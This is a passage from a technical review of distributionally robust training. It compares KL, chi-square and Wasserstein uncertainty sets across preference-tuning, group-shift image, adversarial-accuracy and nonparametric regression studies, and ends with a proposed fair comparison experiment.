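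The squared loss is easier to analyse than the logistic loss. The proof is for models whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, and it requires the responses to cover those features well under every distribution in the ball. The curvature of the loss depends on this coverage, so a small gap in loss implies a small error in the parameters. The squared error then shrinks like d/n, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of parameters. Sahu and Wells expect the argument to extend to DPO if its loss meets similar conditions.

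The rates are equal, but the constants differ. The KL bound contains the square of exp(K/λ), where K is the largest possible loss and λ the lowest temperature. If K is ten times λ, this factor is about 500 million. The Wasserstein bound has no exponential factor of this kind. Both are upper bounds, and they describe how quickly training approaches the best parameters for the ball. How well those parameters do on new users depends on how well the ball matches the distribution shift.

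Sahu and Wells repeated the emotion and ArmoRM tests. Ordinary DPO and REBEL both lost reward as the emotion mixture changed. The robust versions of DPO did modestly better, the KL and Wasserstein versions of REBEL did better still, and a chi-square version was the most stable. On ArmoRM, the robust REBEL versions again led on objectives not used in training. A third test used preferences from HH-RLHF, a data set the models had not trained on, and Sahu and Wells report that robust REBEL outperformed the earlier methods there too. This test is closer to a real shift because the prompts and the source of the preferences both changed.

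The chi-square result needs a caveat. With threshold u and radius ε, the printed formula for the worst-case loss is

$$\min_u\ \left\{u+\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max(\ell_i-u,\,0)^2}\right\}$$

In the printed formula for the chi-square ball, the factor 2ε should be 1 + ε. If every loss is 1 and ε = 0.1, the worst-case loss is 1, but the printed formula's value falls without limit as u decreases. If the code follows this formula, the most stable method in the emotion test may not have used the worst-case loss over a chi-square ball.

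### Networks that fit their training data perfectly

Research on images developed the two approaches separately. For Wasserstein balls, *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2018) fixes a penalty γ on transport instead of controlling the radius. The method takes a few gradient steps on each image to increase the loss minus γ times the squared distance moved, then trains the network on the altered images. If the network is smooth and γ is large enough, these steps lead to the unique maximum of this penalized loss.

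The certificate in this work follows from the Wasserstein dual. At any radius ε, the worst-case loss is at most γε² plus the average penalised loss. In the five-number example with squared loss, setting γ = 5 gives an average penalised loss of 32.5. At ε = 1.51 the certificate is 43.9, close to the exact worst case of 43.7. At ε = 3 it is 77.5, and the exact worst case is 65.6. The certificate is exact only at the radius that the altered examples reach, about 1.27 here. Sinha and colleagues reported that the method matched or beat heuristic adversarial training for imperceptible changes.

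*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2020) shows the main difficulty with reweighting. The study compared ordinary training of large networks with group-robust training, which minimises the loss on the worst of several known groups. One task was to recognise blond hair in the CelebA photographs, where blond men are rare. With the usual settings, both methods reached almost perfect accuracy on the training photographs in every group, but both classified only 41 per cent of new photographs in the worst group correctly.

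The robust objective had no training errors left to correct. If every training example has a loss of 0.001, so does every reweighting of them, and the worst-case loss over any KL ball is also 0.001. This figure is correct for the training photographs, but it doesn't measure the loss on new photographs of blond men, which the network hasn't memorised.

Giving a rare group more weight from the start doesn't solve the problem. For a well-classified example with margin m, the logistic loss is close to exp(−m). Multiplying the loss by 10 gives

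$$10\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-2.3)}$$

so a tenfold weight has the same effect as lowering the margin by 2.3. This matters while margins are around 5. A network that can classify every example correctly can keep lowering its loss by increasing its margins, and once they reach 100 the adjustment is negligible. A KL ball of fixed radius has the same limitation. Its worst-case loss is at most n times the average, which for 100,000 examples amounts to a margin adjustment of no more than 11.5. Under squared loss, a linear model with more parameters than independent examples reaches the same perfect fit from a zero start whatever the positive weights, because every gradient step is a combination of the training inputs and only one such combination fits them all.

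Sagawa and colleagues restored the effect by preventing the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. With a much stronger penalty on large network weights, group-robust training raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA to about 87 per cent, and average accuracy fell by only about one point. Stopping training early also worked. Across two image tasks and one language task, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 points. The penalty alone was not enough, since ordinary training with the same penalty still did badly on the worst group. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark comparison, the KL models trained for only two passes through the data, so they probably kept much of the spread in losses that reweighting depends on.

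Training with a Wasserstein ball can still find errors after a network fits its training data perfectly, provided that it searches the ball properly. Suppose a network classifies an image with a margin of 10, and the margin falls by 100 for each unit that the image moves in the worst direction. At the original image, the loss is only 0.00005 and its slope is 0.0045, so the gradient penalty predicts that a move of 0.2 adds 0.0009 to the loss. The move actually lowers the margin to −10 and raises the loss to about 10. Adversarial training can find this point by taking several steps, whereas the gradient penalty nearly vanishes along with the loss. An implementation that uses only the penalty may therefore become ineffective under the same conditions as reweighting.

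### When a lower worst-case loss means more errors

Image classifiers are usually trained to minimize cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, but their users care about the number of errors. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* proves that worst-case cross-entropy and the worst-case number of errors can rank networks in opposite orders, even when both are computed exactly.

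Two networks classify images into ten classes, and every image in the dataset shows a cat. Network A gives each image a probability of 10.9 per cent for cat and 9.9 per cent for each other class, so it is always right, with a cross-entropy of 2.22. Network B gives each image 49 per cent for cat and 51 per cent for dog, so it is always wrong, but its cross-entropy is only 0.71. Moving the images changes neither network's output, so a robust learner that minimises cross-entropy selects network B at every Wasserstein radius. A KL ball gives the same ranking because each network has the same loss on every image.

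According to the paper's general theorem, a loss always ranks networks by their worst-case error only if it is a positive multiple of the error count plus a constant for each label. Cross-entropy, the hinge loss and the logistic loss do not have this form. They can rank networks differently from the error count even at radius zero, so the mismatch comes from the losses and is no reason to avoid Wasserstein balls in particular. Hu and colleagues show that, for divergence balls, a suitable loss leads to the classifier with the fewest errors. This does not contradict the theorem, because their result concerns only the best possible solution, while the theorem requires the rankings to agree for every possible data set and pair of networks.

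The mismatch occurs in practice. The researchers compared a reference network with eight others on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One of the eight had both higher worst-case accuracy and higher worst-case cross-entropy than the reference network at p = 1, 2 and ∞. The researchers also found individual photographs on which the network with the lower cross-entropy was wrong and the other was right, but they chose those photographs to show the mismatch.

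Measuring the worst-case error directly requires the distance from each image to the nearest misclassified one. Suppose four images have distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 6, and the radius is 1. With p = ∞, the adversary can cause errors on the first two, and accuracy falls to 50 per cent. With p = 2, the squared movements can total at most 4. Moving the first two images uses 1.25, and the remaining 2.75 is enough to move 69 per cent of the third image's mass, so accuracy falls to 33 per cent. With p = 1, it falls to 23 per cent. At the same radius, a lower p lets the adversary use movement left over from easy images on harder ones.

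The next table shows the same pattern in three ResNet-18 networks. The ground cost is the largest change to any pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and labels may not change. Each figure is the lowest accuracy the tested attacks produced, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower.

| Images | Radius | Unaltered | p = ∞ | p = 2 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 84.6% | 55.5% | 25.2% | 12.9% |
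| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 65.5% | 27.7% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 52.9% | 25.3% | 2.7% | 0.0% |

Measured accuracy also depends on the attack. With p = 2, an earlier Wasserstein attack that moves all of an image's mass to one place left the CIFAR-10 network with 46.7 per cent accuracy. Adding more candidate destinations and choosing how much mass to send to each lowered this to 31.4 per cent, and a better search for nearby errors lowered it to 25.2 per cent. A weak attack can therefore make a published accuracy over a Wasserstein ball far too high. These figures do not measure performance on a real shift, because an adversary chose every alteration.

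### Wasserstein training on shifted test sets

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression*, compared Wasserstein training only with ERM on shifted data. In simulations with ten inputs, they trained small networks on 1,000 records, replacing up to a quarter of them with records from a different distribution, and doubled that share in the shifted test sets. They chose the radius by cross-validation and repeated each test 20 times. They also trained on 3,000 handwritten MNIST digits, corrupting some images and swapping their labels for those of similar digits.

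| Test | Shifted share, training / test | ERM | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, prediction error | 0 / 0 | 1.088 | 0.973 |
| Regression, prediction error | 25% / 50% | 1.555 | 1.377 |
| Classification, accuracy | 0 / 0 | 77.2% | 86.8% |
| Classification, accuracy | 5% / 10% | 72.6% | 78.3% |
| Classification, accuracy | 25% / 50% | 49.2% | 50.7% |
| Digits with a bright corner patch, accuracy | 20% / 40% | 83.8% | 85.0% |
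| Digits with random pixel noise, accuracy | 30% / 60% | 78.1% | 77.8% |

Wasserstein training reduced the regression error by about a tenth under the largest shift and by almost as much with no shift. Much of its advantage therefore came from protecting against sampling error. The regression shift changed both the inputs and their relation to the outcome, so the gain on the shifted test set is still useful evidence that robust training did no harm there.

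The classification results are less informative because Liu and colleagues created the shift by reversing labels. If a classifier is right on 86.5 per cent of ordinary records, reversing 10 per cent of the labels at random lowers its accuracy to 0.9 × 86.5 + 0.1 × 13.5 = 79.2 per cent. The observed accuracy was 78.3 per cent. The same calculation for ERM gives 72.7 per cent, and the observed accuracy was 72.6. Almost all of the difference between the two classifiers on the shifted data therefore follows from their difference on ordinary data. When half the labels are reversed, every classifier scores about 50 per cent, however robust it is.

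Liu and colleagues also report a test on "imbalanced" data, where accuracy rose from 44.6 per cent with ERM to 61.3 per cent with the Wasserstein ball. They made this test set by flipping half the labels in one class, so the shares of the underlying groups stayed the same. If they chose the flipped records at random, any prediction for that class is right half the time, and the 16.7-point gain must come from the other class. Wasserstein training evidently improved accuracy on a class that ERM classified poorly. It is unknown whether a KL ball would have improved it more.

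On the digits, the gains were at most 1.2 points, and ERM was slightly better in one of the 18 comparisons. Each test set had 600 images, so half a point is three images.

In the accompanying theory, the trained model's excess loss on any distribution in the ball is at most its excess worst-case loss plus 4εL, where ε is the radius and L is the steepest slope of the loss function. Even perfect robust training can therefore leave an excess loss on a particular shifted population that grows with the radius. For classification with networks that grow with the sample size n, the bound has one term that shrinks as n increases and another that grows if the radius is fixed. With ten inputs and a target function of the lowest smoothness covered, the first term shrinks only like n^(−1/23), ignoring logarithmic factors, and the second grows like ε n^(11/23). The guarantee is useful in large samples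 only if the radius shrinks quickly, so it suits sampling error better than a lasting shift.

### An experiment that would compare the balls fairly

A fair test would train the same network separately with each ball, then compare the two versions under two shifts, one suited to each ball. Language models would be good subjects for this test. A researcher could collect preferences from two groups who disagree about something like answer length, and train on a mixture with 90 per cent from one group. One test set would reverse the shares. Another would keep the shares and preferences but reword the prompts, add typing errors and use unfamiliar spellings. KL should do better on the first and Wasserstein on the second. If one ball did better on both, it would probably be because it regularises the model better in general.

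As in the proposed test of combined sets, the researcher would choose radii that raise the average preference loss on unshifted data by the same amount, for example 2 per cent over ordinary training. The Wasserstein version should search for altered embeddings in several steps, and the gradient penalty should be reported separately so that a failure of that approximation doesn't count against the ball. The researcher should tune early stopping and the weight penalty just as carefully for ordinary training, and report the untrained model's scores alongside the others. Repeating the experiment with training continued to a near-perfect fit would show how much of each ball's protection remains.

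For every run, the report should give the estimated worst-case loss over the ball and the loss on each shifted test set. If two models have accuracies near 70 per cent and independent errors, each test set needs about 4,200 preference pairs for a difference of two percentage points to equal two standard errors. Each setting also needs several training runs, because a large test set doesn't reduce the variation between runs.
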